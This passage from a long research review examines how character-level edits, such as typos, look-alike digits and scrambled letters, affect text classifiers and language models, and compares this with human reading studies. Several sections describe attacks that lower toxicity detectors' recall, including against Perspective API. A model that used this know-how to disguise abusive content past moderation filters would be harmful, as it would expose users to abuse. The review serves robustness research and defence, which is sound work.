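They found the largest possible change, called the *Lipschitz constant*, by calculating how much each layer of the network could enlarge a difference in its input and multiplying the results. In classifiers with ordinary training, the product was between 129 and 2,850 on film-review sentences, far too large to guarantee anything. They therefore built the limit into the training by dividing each layer's output by the most that the layer could enlarge a difference, so that one edit could change the gap by at most 1. In one comparison, this lowered accuracy on clean sentences from 87.2% to 66.6%. Giving every sentence the more common label would have scored 55.7%.

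The table shows results on news stories for one of their classifiers, a small convolutional network that combines neighbouring characters in short windows and has no tokeniser.

| Accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 74.80% | 74.80% |
| After a search for the worst edit | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| After trying every possible edit | 62.07% | too slow to measure |
| Guaranteed | 38.80% | 13.93% |

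For one edit, the search missed almost nothing. The guarantee covered only 38.80% of the stories, although 62.07% withstood every possible edit. A missing guarantee therefore doesn't mean that a classifier is easy to mislead on that text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes the same point about such methods in general. For two edits, the share of stories that withstand every possible pair must be between 13.93% and 46.47%.

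A guarantee that covers every edit within a given distance also covers edits that change the meaning. Replacing one letter turns "The film is not funny" into "The film is now funny", and a classifier that kept the same label would be wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced this problem by forbidding changes that produced another word in the vocabulary. Levenshtein distance doesn't exclude such changes, so some of the worst-case loss can come from edits that should change the label.

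### Why subword tokens make guarantees hard

This method doesn't work on BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that it would need a limit on how much one edit can change the tokeniser's output, and nobody had a method for calculating that limit. Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and GPT, also have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form. Jones and colleagues note that some standard gradient searches don't work on BERT either, because they need a fixed input length and a typo can change the number of tokens.

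*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) counts edits to tokens instead of characters, using RoBERTa as the classifier. The method makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes random tokens from each, classifies the copies and takes the majority label. When the deletions remove all the altered tokens, the remaining text could also have been produced from the original. Similar texts therefore get similar distributions of labels, and the size of the majority determines how many token edits can be made without changing the result. This guarantee holds with high probability.

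A guarantee that holds up to a set number of token edits can still protect poorly against typos. In the invented vocabulary, changing one character to turn "weathering" into "w3athering" takes four token edits, so a guarantee for three wouldn't cover it. *CluCERT*, a 2025 method for language models, counts replaced units and doesn't allow insertions or deletions, so its guarantee wouldn't cover an extra space that splits a word in two.

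Voting also requires many runs of the classifier. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 runs to choose a label and another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the checking step to a single run, but the resulting guarantee limits only the average share of texts that pass the check with a changed label. It doesn't apply to any particular text, and their main results are for images.

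### One telling word or several

The difference between random and targeted edits depends on how many words support the label. In a ten-word review with one telling word, a targeted edit needs to damage only that word, and a single edit to a random word hits it one time in ten. In a 100-word review with three words that are each enough for the right label, an editor who knows those words needs three edits. Three edits to different random words would hit all three only about once in 160,000 attempts. The longer review is safer in both cases, but far more so against random edits. High coverage removes much of this protection, as in the earlier three-word calculation.

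The search results are consistent with this. BERT's label changed after an average of 1.47 edits on film-review sentences and 3.68 on news stories. The news stories are also longer, at roughly 240 characters compared with 106, so the search changed about 1.5% of the characters in both. However, topic and sentiment are different tasks, so length may not be the only reason the news stories needed more edits.

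In the 2025 experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the same kind of small network on single-sentence and full-length film reviews. In one setting, both classifiers were right about 70% of the time on clean text. When the researchers tried every possible single-character edit, accuracy fell by 24 points on the single sentences and by 9 on the full reviews. Within each type of text, those that withstood every edit were also longer on average, but only by about 12% for news stories and 17% for film-review sentences. Length is therefore an imperfect guide to how many words in a text indicate its class.

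Random typos can be a particularly bad test of offensive-language detection. In a friendly 100-word post with one insult, detection depends on that one word, and the other 99 may even count as evidence that the post is harmless. Editing one random word would change the insult only 1% of the time, so the classifier would look safe on such posts. A writer who disguises only the insult could still make the classifier miss every such post it would otherwise catch.

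## What people can read and what they write

Someone who disguises an insult usually still wants other people to understand it. Most of the classifier experiments so far rely on the assumption that people would understand the altered text. If people can't read a message either, a wrong label doesn't show a weakness specific to the classifier. It therefore matters how well people can read altered text and how they alter text themselves.

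### The claim about first and last letters

In September 2003, a message with scrambled words spread online. It claimed that a researcher at Cambridge University had found that people can easily read such text as long as the first and last letters of each word are in place. Matt Davis, who worked at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of nobody there who had done this research. The idea seems to go back to a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham.

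For that thesis, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, Rawlinson (1976) ran about 36 experiments with adults and children. In one design, he kept the first two and last two letters of each word and scrambled the rest, so "weathering" could become "wehtaireng". A comparison text replaced the middle letters with x's, as in "wexxxxxxng". If people read the scrambled version better, they must be getting information from letters in the wrong place. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify middle letters largely independently of their position, and that a large enough sample of a word's letters can be enough to recognise it. In a 1999 letter quoted by Davis, Rawlinson wrote that scrambling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. One fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a whole page.

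The online message went further than this, and Davis calls its claim clearly wrong. If only the first and last letters mattered, nobody could tell "salt" from "slat". He also gives a sentence that follows the rule but is hard to read: "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet". (It is about a doctor who has admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient.)

Davis suggests several reasons why the original message was easy to read. Words of two or three letters can't change under the rule, so most of the small grammatical words stayed intact. In one sentence, 8 of the 15 words had all their letters in order. Many of the scrambled words had only neighbouring letters swapped, none of them spelled another word, and the text was predictable. A later page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit shows that difficulty depends on how the letters are scrambled.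 Most people easily read "Cmabrigde", the message's version of "Cambridge", but "Cragdimbe" follows the same rule and is much harder.

### The cost of swapped letters

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much swapped letters slow people down. They tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, they swapped two neighbouring letters in the content words of more than four letters, which made up about 40% of the words.

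| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Start of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

Swaps at the start of words also made readers look back more often. Returns to earlier words made up 15% of their eye fixations with normal text and 21.5% with these swaps. The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, but half of them reported not understanding a few words.

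This coverage is similar to the highest typo rate in Tang and colleagues' tests, at which BERT lost 19 points of accuracy on film-review sentences. People seem to cope much better, but the comparison is loose because the typos in the BERT test included missing and wrong letters, which are harder for people too.

Rayner and colleagues also report a 1975 experiment in which Rayner and Kaiser replaced letters instead of swapping them. Reading time doubled when the new letters were inside the word and looked like the old ones ("pncblem"). It tripled with dissimilar letters inside the word ("prkylem") and quadrupled with dissimilar letters at the start ("fyoblem"). Comprehension fell in every condition except the one with similar letters inside the word. Zhuo and colleagues found that shuffled letters also harmed a language model less than lost ones did.

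Rayner and colleagues conclude that readers can't rely on context alone. If the rest of the sentence were enough to identify the word, "prkylem" would be as easy to read as "probelm". Context probably still helps, since Davis lists predictability among the reasons the scrambled message was easy to read, but readers also need letters from the word itself.

These results also count against the idea that people recognise words mainly by their outline. Swapping the "l" and the "e" in "problem" changes the pattern of tall and short letters, yet "probelm" is easy to read. Larson (2005) makes this argument in *Rscheearch Shmecsearch* and says reading psychologists agree that people recognise a word's letters in parallel. Davis is more cautious, because other experiments found that mixed capitals, as in "PrObLeM", slow reading substantially.

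### Digits that look like letters

Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested whether people process a look-alike digit as a letter. They showed Spanish students a string of characters for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, followed by a second string such as MATERIAL. The students pressed a button to say whether the second string was a real word. People do this faster if the first string, known as a *prime*, has already activated the word. The table shows average response times in the second of two experiments, which had 24 participants.

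| Prime | Response time |
|---|---|
| The word itself (MATERIAL) | 558 ms |
| Look-alike digits (M4T3R14L) | 563 ms |
| Look-alike symbols, such as € for E | 556 ms |
| Other digits (M6T2R76L) | 599 ms |
| Other symbols | 581 ms |
| Other letters (MOTURUOL) | 607 ms |

The look-alike digits and symbols worked about as well as the word itself, with no statistically reliable difference between the three. Other digits were much less effective, so the effect depends on the characters' shapes. None of the students had previous experience with this kind of spelling.

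A tokeniser discards the shapes of characters, so a model needs enough examples in its training text to learn that "3" sometimes stands for "e".

Perea and colleagues tested single words at a very early stage of recognition, so their experiment doesn't show that a whole page of such words is effortless to read. They suggest that the effect might be much weaker with several digits in a row.

Priming experiments also complicate the idea that the outer letters are special. In *Masked Form Priming as a Function of Letter Position*, primes with wrong final letters were the most effective, and primes with wrong middle letters had no clear advantage over those with wrong first letters. The outer letters matter in sentence reading, where Rayner and colleagues measured their effect, but perhaps not at every stage of recognising a word.

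### Words that people can read and models can't

Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, asked people which altered words they could read. They took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced some of the letters with similar characters from more than 100 writing systems. An annotator saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original or a surrounding sentence, and either chose the more legible one or marked the pair "equally legible" or "both illegible". The resulting dataset, LEGIT, contains judgements from 150 people.

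Three people judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49% of the pairs, and at least two agreed for 93%, so legibility isn't purely a matter of taste. A statistical model that used only the share of letters replaced and how closely the replacements matched the originals correctly predicted whether a word was legible 68% of the time, while a model that processed images of the words was right 87% of the time. The number of changed letters is therefore a poor guide to whether people can still read a word.

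Seth and colleagues then gave GPT-3 1,000 altered words that annotators had marked as legible and asked it for the originals. Its accuracy fell as the share of replaced letters rose. It did about as badly on even lightly altered words from LEGIT as on words in which an older program had replaced every letter. They also altered 2,000 comments to test Detoxify, a BERT-based classifier for toxic comments. Their alterations lowered its performance more than the older program's did, although the older program's words became very hard to read when it replaced a large share of the letters.

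In the Detoxify test, the image model, rather than people, judged whether words were legible. In earlier testing, annotators judged about 9% of the words it had passed as legible to be illegible. The annotators' judgements are imperfect too, because they only clicked on a word and never typed what they thought it was. Someone shown "ban" as an altered form of "man" would find it legible but read the wrong word. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words for this reason. On the other hand, many of the words would have been easier to read in a sentence, so the dataset probably underestimates what people can read in practice.

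Models newer than GPT-3 can still fail on text that looks normal to people. Qwen3-30B, for example, often failed on maths problems that contained invisible characters.

### Unnoticed, readable with effort, unreadable

"Readable" can mean that people don't notice an edit or that they can work out the word if they try. The table separates these cases, although the boundaries depend on the reader, the word and the sentence.

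| Degree | Effect on a reader | Typical edits |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | Reads the intended word without seeing an edit | Invisible characters, close look-alike letters, some swaps inside words |
| Readable with effort | Understands the text but reads more slowly | Swaps at the start of words, a few wrong letters |
| Unreadable | Can't recover the word, or guesses a different one | Several missing or wrong letters in one word, with little context |

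Readers can miss even visible typos, as they did with most single typos in Sun and colleagues' three-second test. But an edit they miss in one word can become tiring when it affects forty words out of a hundred, as the reading speeds show.

Most tests of classifiers didn't include readers, so we can only estimate how readable their most heavily altered text is. In Kumar and colleagues' noisiest film reviews, a good share of the words have two or more wrong letters. Many of these words would resemble "prkylem", the type that tripled reading time and lowered comprehension, so the reviews are probably near the boundary between hard to read and unreadable. Zhuo and colleagues' text with typos in every word ("w0adl" for "world") is probably mostly unreadable. At the harshest level in Huertas-García and colleagues' experiments, people can probably still read words with symbols between the letters,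 but some of the words with reversed syllables would be very hard to work out, especially at 65% coverage.

HotFlip's edits were much lighter, and readers in that study labelled the altered news stories almost as accurately as the clean ones. Measuring how accurately people label a text is a better check than asking whether each word is legible, since people may be able to tell that a message is offensive without making out every word.

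A check like this can also show how much of a drop in F1 is the classifier's own failure. In the invented collection with 200 offensive messages, heavy edits lowered the classifier's hits from 180 to 100. Suppose people recognised 150 of the altered messages as offensive and missed the other 50. Then at least 30 of the classifier's 80 lost hits would be messages that people still recognised as offensive.

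### Ten kinds of alteration on Facebook

Artificial edits may also differ from the ones people make. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) lists ten kinds of edit, taken from earlier papers and from public Facebook posts that ask readers to like, comment or share, known as *engagement bait*. They include swapped letters, letters replaced by neighbours on the keyboard, repeated or missing vowels, look-alike characters, and spaces or punctuation inside words. The researchers give no frequencies, but they say that neighbouring-key replacements, swaps and vowel changes occur naturally more often than random spaces.

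However, their classifier test was artificial. They altered every word longer than two characters in a test set of real posts, choosing the kind of alteration at random. Coverage was therefore close to 100%, far higher than in most of the other experiments.

Bhalerao and colleagues also tried two cleaning rules. One removes a character repeatedly inserted between the letters of a word, and the other replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters. The table gives the AUROC of two classifiers. FastText is an older method that represents a word by averaging vectors for the character sequences in it.

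| Classifier | Unaltered posts | Altered posts | Altered posts after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| FastText, trained on 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |

Random ranking gives 0.5, so the alterations removed about half of each classifier's advantage over chance. The rules address five of the ten kinds of alteration, but they recovered almost three quarters of FastText's loss. Perhaps these five kinds do more harm than the others, or undoing them leaves enough intact words for the rest to matter less. The rules recovered only about a third of BERT's loss. This was the uncased version, whose tokeniser already deletes accents and zero-width characters, so the rules had less to repair.

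The third countermeasure was a new way to represent words, which gives similar vectors to words with similar spellings. It compares each word with a few hundred reference words, using this formula for words that aren't identical:

similarity = length of the shorter word / Levenshtein distance

"Weathr" is one edit away from "weather", so their similarity is 6/1, or 6. "Garden" is five edits away, so its similarity to "weather" is 6/5, or 1.2. A small neural network then turns the list of similarities into a vector that also reflects which words usually occur nearby. With this method and both cleaning rules, AUROC fell only from 0.704 to 0.673. But FastText with the same rules scored higher on both unaltered and altered posts, so most of the practical benefit seems to come from the simple rules.

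### Alterations found in users' own text

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered forms of words from 18.3 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments, news comments and search queries. They looked for words that sound similar but are spelled differently, using a program based on Soundex, a code for surnames that keeps the first letter and mostly ignores vowels, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. They extended the code to treat a zero as an "o", for example, and kept only spellings within a set number of edits of the original word.

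Writers often repeated letters ("diiirty"), hyphenated words, replaced letters with others that sound similar, or used capitals to highlight a second word inside the first, as in "democRATs". The last kind doesn't fit the usual definition of a perturbation, because the capitals add an insult that isn't in the ordinary spelling. A program that changes the capitals back to lower case restores the word but removes the insult.

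Many artificial edits are rare in people's writing. Le and colleagues used TextBugger, a program that imitates human typos, to alter five common offensive words. Of the resulting forms, 52% had been written by at least 50 Reddit users. For a list of more than 3,000 offensive words, only 7% of the program's forms occurred in 34 million news comments. For two programs that mostly use accents or look-alike characters, the figure was less than 1%. Classifiers may therefore be weak against edits that hardly anyone makes, and testing them on those edits reveals little about how they handle the ones people do make.

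The researchers then inserted the collected forms into 200 toxic comments and tested Perspective API, a Google service many websites have used to score comments for toxicity. Its performance score fell from 0.95 on clean comments to 0.90 when 25% of each comment was altered at random, and to 0.82 when 50% was altered. The paper calls this score precision, but it is probably recall, because if every comment is toxic there can be no false alarms and precision would always be 1. With 20 false alarms, as in the invented collection, a fall in recall from 0.95 to 0.82 would lower F1 from 0.93 to 0.85.

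This is a fairly small loss for such high coverage. Perspective API was trained on millions of online comments, which probably included many of these spellings. Familiarity also helped a BERT classifier that Le and colleagues had trained on altered words from a separate collection of news comments. Its score stayed nearly constant in the same test.

### One altered word per comment

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used the same collection of altered words to build a test set, but changed only one word in each comment. They started with toxic comments from a public dataset and targeted the edit by using a BERT classifier to find the word that most affected its output. They then replaced this word with a form that users had written elsewhere. The sentences averaged about 12 words, so the edit covered roughly 8% of the words.

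Five crowd workers rated each altered comment. The researchers removed comments in which workers couldn't find the altered word or rated it as unconvincing, which left 1,339 of 2,120. Workers rejected more than 30% of the edits that deleted letters or used special characters, but only about 11% of those that used capitals to form a second word. But workers saw the clean comment next to the altered one, so their ratings don't show whether they could have read the altered word without the clean one.

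Perspective API recognised 81.4% of the clean comments as toxic and 67.2% of the altered ones. Altering one important word lowered its rate by 14 points, compared with 5 when Le and colleagues altered a quarter of each comment at random. The two tests used different comments and possibly different versions of the service, but the contrast fits the earlier experiments on targeted edits. BERT recognised 55.7% of the altered comments. RoBERTa recognised the most clean comments, 91.5%, but fewer altered ones than BERT, so its rate fell by at least 35 points.

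Spelling correctors fixed some kinds of alteration much better than others. Google's search suggestions corrected 70% of words with repeated letters but only 32% of those with special characters. Scores for words with changed capitals were above 90%, but the researchers converted the output to lower case before checking it, so a corrector could pass this test without correcting anything.

Results for a commercial service can also go out of date quickly. Ye and colleagues repeated four examples from older papers in which a small edit had lowered Perspective API's toxicity score to between 0.07 and 0.27. By 2022, the same altered sentences scored between 0.55 and 0.88. The service may have become more robust in general, or its developers may have fixed these particular weaknesses.

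### What the collections miss

These tests can show how a classifier responds when a given share of words is altered, but they don't measure how many words people alter in actual messages. Le and colleagues collected individual words and inserted them into clean comments, and the Facebook researchers altered almost everything. Ye and colleagues removed comments with non-standard words from their source data before adding their own alterations, which probably excluded many comments that users had altered.

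The search method also misses some alterations, such as code words that sound completely different, because it looks for words with similar sounds and spellings. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a searchable database of the collected spellings, is built on the same method and has the same limit.

A larger gap comes from text that nobody flagged. Suppose people post 1,000 disguised insults. A filter catches 600, users report another 100, and neither catches the other 300. If researchers collect only the 700 flagged posts, the filter's recall will seem to be 86%, when it is actually 60%. If they collect only the user reports, its recall will seem to be zero. To avoid both errors, researchers would have to label a random sample of all posts, and even then the labellers might miss the best-disguised insults.

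NoisyHate contains only toxic comments, so it also lacks the harmless altered text people write, such as "sooo happy" and "pls". It therefore can't be used to measure how many false alarms a classifier would raise. A classifier that flagged every word with a repeated letter would catch all the "stuppppid" comments in the test set, but it would also flag "sooo happy".

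## Experiments that vary the surrounding text

People usually see an altered word in a sentence, where the surrounding words can help them work it out. The rest of a message can help a classifier in two ways. It can make the altered word easier to identify, or it can contain enough other evidence for the classifier to choose the right label without identifying the word. Both lead to the same correct label, so an F1 score doesn't show which one occurred. But they fail under different conditions, because the first depends on what is left of the altered word and the second depends on the evidence in the rest of the message.

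### Identifying the word, or doing without it

In "the film was b_d", the letters fit both "bad" and "bed". The words before them make "bad" far more likely. Bayes' rule, a standard rule of probability, combines the two kinds of evidence:

P(word | form, context) ∝ P(form | word) × P(word | context)

The left side is the probability that the writer meant a particular word, given its altered form and the context. On the right, P(form | word) is how often people who mean that word write it in this form, and P(word | context) is how likely the word is at that point in the sentence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities we divide each product by the sum of all the products. This form of the rule assumes that the way people alter a word doesn't depend on the words around it.

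Suppose people leave out the middle letter of "bad" and "bed" equally often, 1% of the time, and write "bd". Suppose also that the word after "the film was" is "bad" 2% of the time and "bed" 0.001% of the time. Multiplying each word's frequency by 1% gives 0.0002 for "bad" and 0.0000001 for "bed", so the probability that "bd" means "bad" is 99.95%. If the word after "he stayed in" is "bed" 5% of the time and "bad" 0.01% of the time, the probability that "bd" means "bed" there is 99.8%.

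Context matters more when more words fit the remaining letters. "Disapp_intment" fits only one English word, so the context isn't needed to identify it. If someone blanks out the whole word, the context is the only evidence left. After "the film was", "good" may well be more common than "bad", so a model that guessed the most likely word could turn a complaint into praise.

The other way to keep the label doesn't depend on recognising the altered word. A very simple classifier might add up a score for each word it recognises: −3 for "bad", −2 for "dull", −1 for "long" and +2 for "lovely". It labels the text "criticism" if the total is below zero. In "the film was b_d, dull and far too long", changing "bad" to "b_d" raises the total from −6 to −3, so the label stays the same. In "the film was b_d, but the music was lovely", the same change raises the total from −1 to +2, and the label changes.

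### Deleting the altered word

To find out whether the other words are enough, researchers can delete the altered word and check whether the label is still correct.

| Label with the altered word | Label with the word deleted | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The other words are enough, whether or not the model identified the altered one |
| Correct | Wrong | The model got useful information from the altered word |
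| Wrong | Correct | The altered word misled the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | The other words aren't enough, and the altered word didn't make up for it |

The test is imperfect because deleting a word can leave an odd sentence like "the film was", which may itself disturb the classifier. A classifier that labels all uninformative text as criticism would also pass the test on every negative review, so the test needs messages from both classes. If the label is correct only when the altered word is present, the model may have identified the word from its letters alone or with help from the context. To tell which, researchers also have to give the model the altered word by itself.

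### The same word with and without a paragraph

Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze?*, compared how well language models identify altered words alone and in a paragraph. They first tested words without context, applying nine kinds of alteration to 7,911 English words. Some respell the word so it sounds the same, some are typos, and others use look-alike characters. Five people each looked at 500 altered words and identified 62% to 68% of them. GPT-4, the strongest of the 2023 models they tested, did better than people on typos and look-alike characters and slightly worse on respellings. Smaller models that anyone can download did much worse than people on look-alike characters.

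All the models had more trouble with short words than with long ones. This fits the formula, since a damaged short word usually resembles more words than a damaged long one does.

For the test with context, Moffett and Dhingra altered one random word in each of 5,000 scientific abstracts. The abstracts appeared after the three models in this test were released, so the models can't have memorised them. The researchers used six of the nine kinds of alteration, mixed so that people would be expected to recover about 65% of the words without context. Each model received the altered word once by itself and once in the full abstract. The table combines the results for respellings, typos and look-alike characters, which were similar.

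| Model | Recovered alone | Recovered in the abstract | Of words missed alone, share recovered in the abstract | Of words recovered alone, share missed in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 57% | 75% | 51% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 66% | 38% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 64% | 43% | 16% |

Context raised recovery by 13 to 18 points, but the models were still roughly twice as likely to recover a word within the abstract if they had recovered it on its own. Moffett and Dhingra conclude that context makes recovery easier without solving the problem.

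Part of this link may come from the words themselves. A rare technical term is hard to recognise from damaged letters and also hard to predict from the sentence, so a model can miss it both times for different reasons. The experiment also has no condition in which the word is completely blank, so we can't tell how often a model combined the letters with the context and how often it could have guessed the word from the context alone.

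The last column shows that context sometimes did harm. In the formula, a common word that fits the sentence can outweigh a rarer word that fits the letters better. The longer prompt may also have confused these fairly small models.

### From recovered words to labels

Moffett and Dhingra also asked the three models to rate 2,830 social media comments for hateful, offensive and toxic language. They altered 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the words in each comment, starting with those that mattered most to a RoBERTa hate-speech detector. For look-alike characters, the table compares each model's AUROC when 50% of the words were altered with how many words it had recovered in the abstracts.

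| Model | Words recovered in the abstracts | AUROC, clean comments | AUROC, half the words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 74% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Llama-2-13B recovered the most words but lost twice as much as Llama-2-7B, so word recovery alone does not explain the losses. Perhaps Llama-2-7B got more of its evidence from the intact words, or relied less on the altered ones to begin with. The AUROCs are averages over the three labels and hide some differences between them. Nobody relabelled the comments after the edits, so some of the loss may come from comments that the edits made ambiguous to people.

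A repair test gives more direct evidence about Mistral-7B. The researchers trained ByT5, the byte-level model, to restore single words containing look-alike characters, then used it to clean the comments before Mistral rated them. This raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.77. Most of Mistral's loss therefore came from altered words it couldn't use, and the intact half of each comment hadn't made up for them. ByT5 restored each word without context, so the altered forms still contained most of the missing information. However, ByT5 had trained on the same kinds of alteration as those in the test, which made its task easier than repairing unfamiliar edits.

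### A test in which context hardly mattered

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, varied scrambling and context separately and found that context had almost no effect. They shuffled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a word's inner letters. With half of them shuffled, for example, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They kept the same five percentages of the surrounding words, replacing each removed word with an underscore, which gave 25 combinations.

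They measured the result inside three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. In each layer, they compared the vector for the intact word, *a*, with the vector at the last fragment of the scrambled word, *b*, using the cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

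At the input, the scrambled word's vector was unrelated to the original's. Their similarity then rose from layer to layer, by an amount that depended on the scrambling. In the final layer, it was about 0.5 for fully scrambled words. The paper calls the match for the most lightly scrambled words near-perfect, but it also reports a 30% gap between them and the fully scrambled words, which would put the lightly scrambled words at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The amount of context made almost no difference, even for fully scrambled words. Similarity dropped slightly only when all the context was removed.

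Attention within the word followed the same pattern. As scrambling increased, the last fragment attended more to the word's own fragments, and removing the context hardly changed this in the 3-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues conclude that language models rely mainly on the form of a word, whereas people turn to context when the form isn't enough.

This result seems to contradict the abstracts test, but there are reasons not to apply it directly to classifiers. The experiment measured the similarity of vectors, not labels. Wei and colleagues found that a lower similarity score usually went with a larger change in the model's predictions of how the text would continue. But they tested this by varying the scrambling, so it doesn't show that the score also reflects the effects of context. And the score can't measure support from other words, which can keep a label correct even if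 the altered word's vector never recovers.

The choice of words also limited how much context could help. Every test word had at least ten letters, kept its first and last letters, and was a single token when spelled correctly. "Relatinioshp" still has all the letters of "relationship", and no other English word fits them. Context would matter much more for a word like "b_d", which could be "bad", "bed" or "bid".

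Llama models are also decoders, so later words can't affect the vector at an altered word. In "the film was b_d, dull and far too long", removing "dull" couldn't change the similarity score for "b_d". In the abstracts test, the model wrote its answer after the whole paragraph, so the answer could depend on the words on both sides of an altered word. An encoder like BERT can use the words on both sides when it computes the vector at the altered word. The decoder design explains only part of the result, though, since removing the earlier words didn't matter much either.

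The experiment shows that models can largely recover a long scrambled word without context. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that chat models reassemble correctly spelled words from single letters.

### Guessing a word from its neighbours

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an older system, DISP, that does the opposite. Once it finds a suspicious word, it ignores the word's letters and chooses a replacement using only P(word | context). One BERT model marks each token as altered or unaltered. DISP then covers each suspicious token with a blank marker, and a second BERT model estimates the missing word's vector from the two tokens on either side. DISP fills the gap with the known word whose vector is closest and passes the text to an ordinary BERT classifier.

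The researchers tested DISP on SST-2's single sentences, which average 19 words, and on IMDb's full film reviews, which average 262. For each text, they made 50 altered versions and kept one that changed BERT's label or, if none did, the one that left BERT least confident. The table averages the results for inserted, deleted and swapped characters.

| Accuracy | SST-2 sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|
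| BERT, clean text | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| BERT, altered text | 66.1% | 85.8% |
| BERT, altered text after DISP | 82.9% | 93.0% |

DISP recovered 64% of the loss on single sentences and 85% on full IMDb reviews. Zhou and colleagues attribute the better result on reviews to their richer context, which they say helps DISP restore words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the part of DISP that guesses the missing word gets only two tokens on either side, however long the review is.

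Support from other words probably explains more. Even without DISP, BERT lost 26 points on the single sentences but only 8 on the full reviews, so something in the long reviews was already helping it keep the right label. DISP found only about half of the altered tokens in the long reviews, compared with nearly 90% in the sentences, yet accuracy on the reviews came close to its original level. Most of the alterations it missed therefore seem to have done little harm.

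However, the comparison makes long reviews look somewhat safer than they are, because the search was more likely to miss the most damaging edit in a long review. Fifty versions can cover most of the words in a 19-word sentence, but only a small share of those in a 262-word review.

Two of DISP's guesses show that context is sometimes enough to get the right label and sometimes not. In one sentence, it replaced a misspelled "original" with "imaginative", which is the wrong word but leads to the right label. In another, "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", it replaced the last word with "that", and BERT labelled the complaint as praise. Almost any word could follow the colon, so the context didn't help, but most readers would recognise "disappointment" from its letters.

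A third sentence had three misspelled words. DISP correctly restored "painfully" but turned "funny" into "silly" and "bad" into "one", and BERT labelled the praise as criticism. The neighbouring words that DISP needed were also misspelled, which happens more often at high coverage.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the words that DISP had marked in the SST-2 sentences with the correct ones, average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 87.5%, so DISP's wrong guesses had lowered accuracy by almost 5 points. Running a spelling corrector before DISP raised accuracy more, to 89.6%, which suggests that using letters and context together works better than using context alone.

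In some tasks, the surrounding words can do little to make up for an altered one. Judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable is an example, because a single wrong word can make a sentence unacceptable however many correct words surround it. When BERT did this task, character edits lowered its accuracy from 85% to between 12% and 18%. But a misspelling could arguably make the sentence unacceptable to people too, which weakens the test.

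### Missing words and misspelled words

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (September 2026), Garg and Beck compared four ways of corrupting a text. They deleted words, replaced them with common function words such as "the" and "of", shuffled their inner letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim." They tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. They left the answer choices and the part of the passage that contained the answer intact, so the correct answer stayed the same.

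Deletion and replacement lowered accuracy the most, shuffled letters lowered it less, and irrelevant sentences lowered it the least. The difference between shuffling and deletion is relevant to the deletion test, although Garg and Beck compared average accuracy instead of testing each text both ways. If the models had relied only on the intact words, shuffling a word's letters would have done as much harm as deleting the word. The smaller loss suggests that they got information from many of the misspelled words. Abusaqer and Saquer's results for lightly damaged tweets also suggest this.

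When half of one science question is corrupted by shuffling letters, it begins "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly", which is still easy to understand. With words deleted instead, it reads "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" The comparison isn't quite even, because the shuffling skips words of up to three letters, so heavy shuffling leaves more of the text intact than heavy deletion. The deletions also produce sentences unlike ordinary text. Because the questions have specific answers, the results don't show how often the remaining words would be enough to assign a label.

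Garg and Beck also trained two small models on clean number sequences, then tested them on sequences with some numbers replaced by zeros. A model can continue "2, 4, 0, 8, 10" with 12 without working out that the zero stands for a 6, much as a classifier can label a review without identifying every word. When zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, the larger model still predicted the next number correctly 95% of the time. It had seen no corrupted sequences in training, so it must have learned this tolerance from clean data. Its accuracy fell to 67% when zeros replaced 30% of the numbers, and to 23% when they replaced half.

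### Where the repair happens

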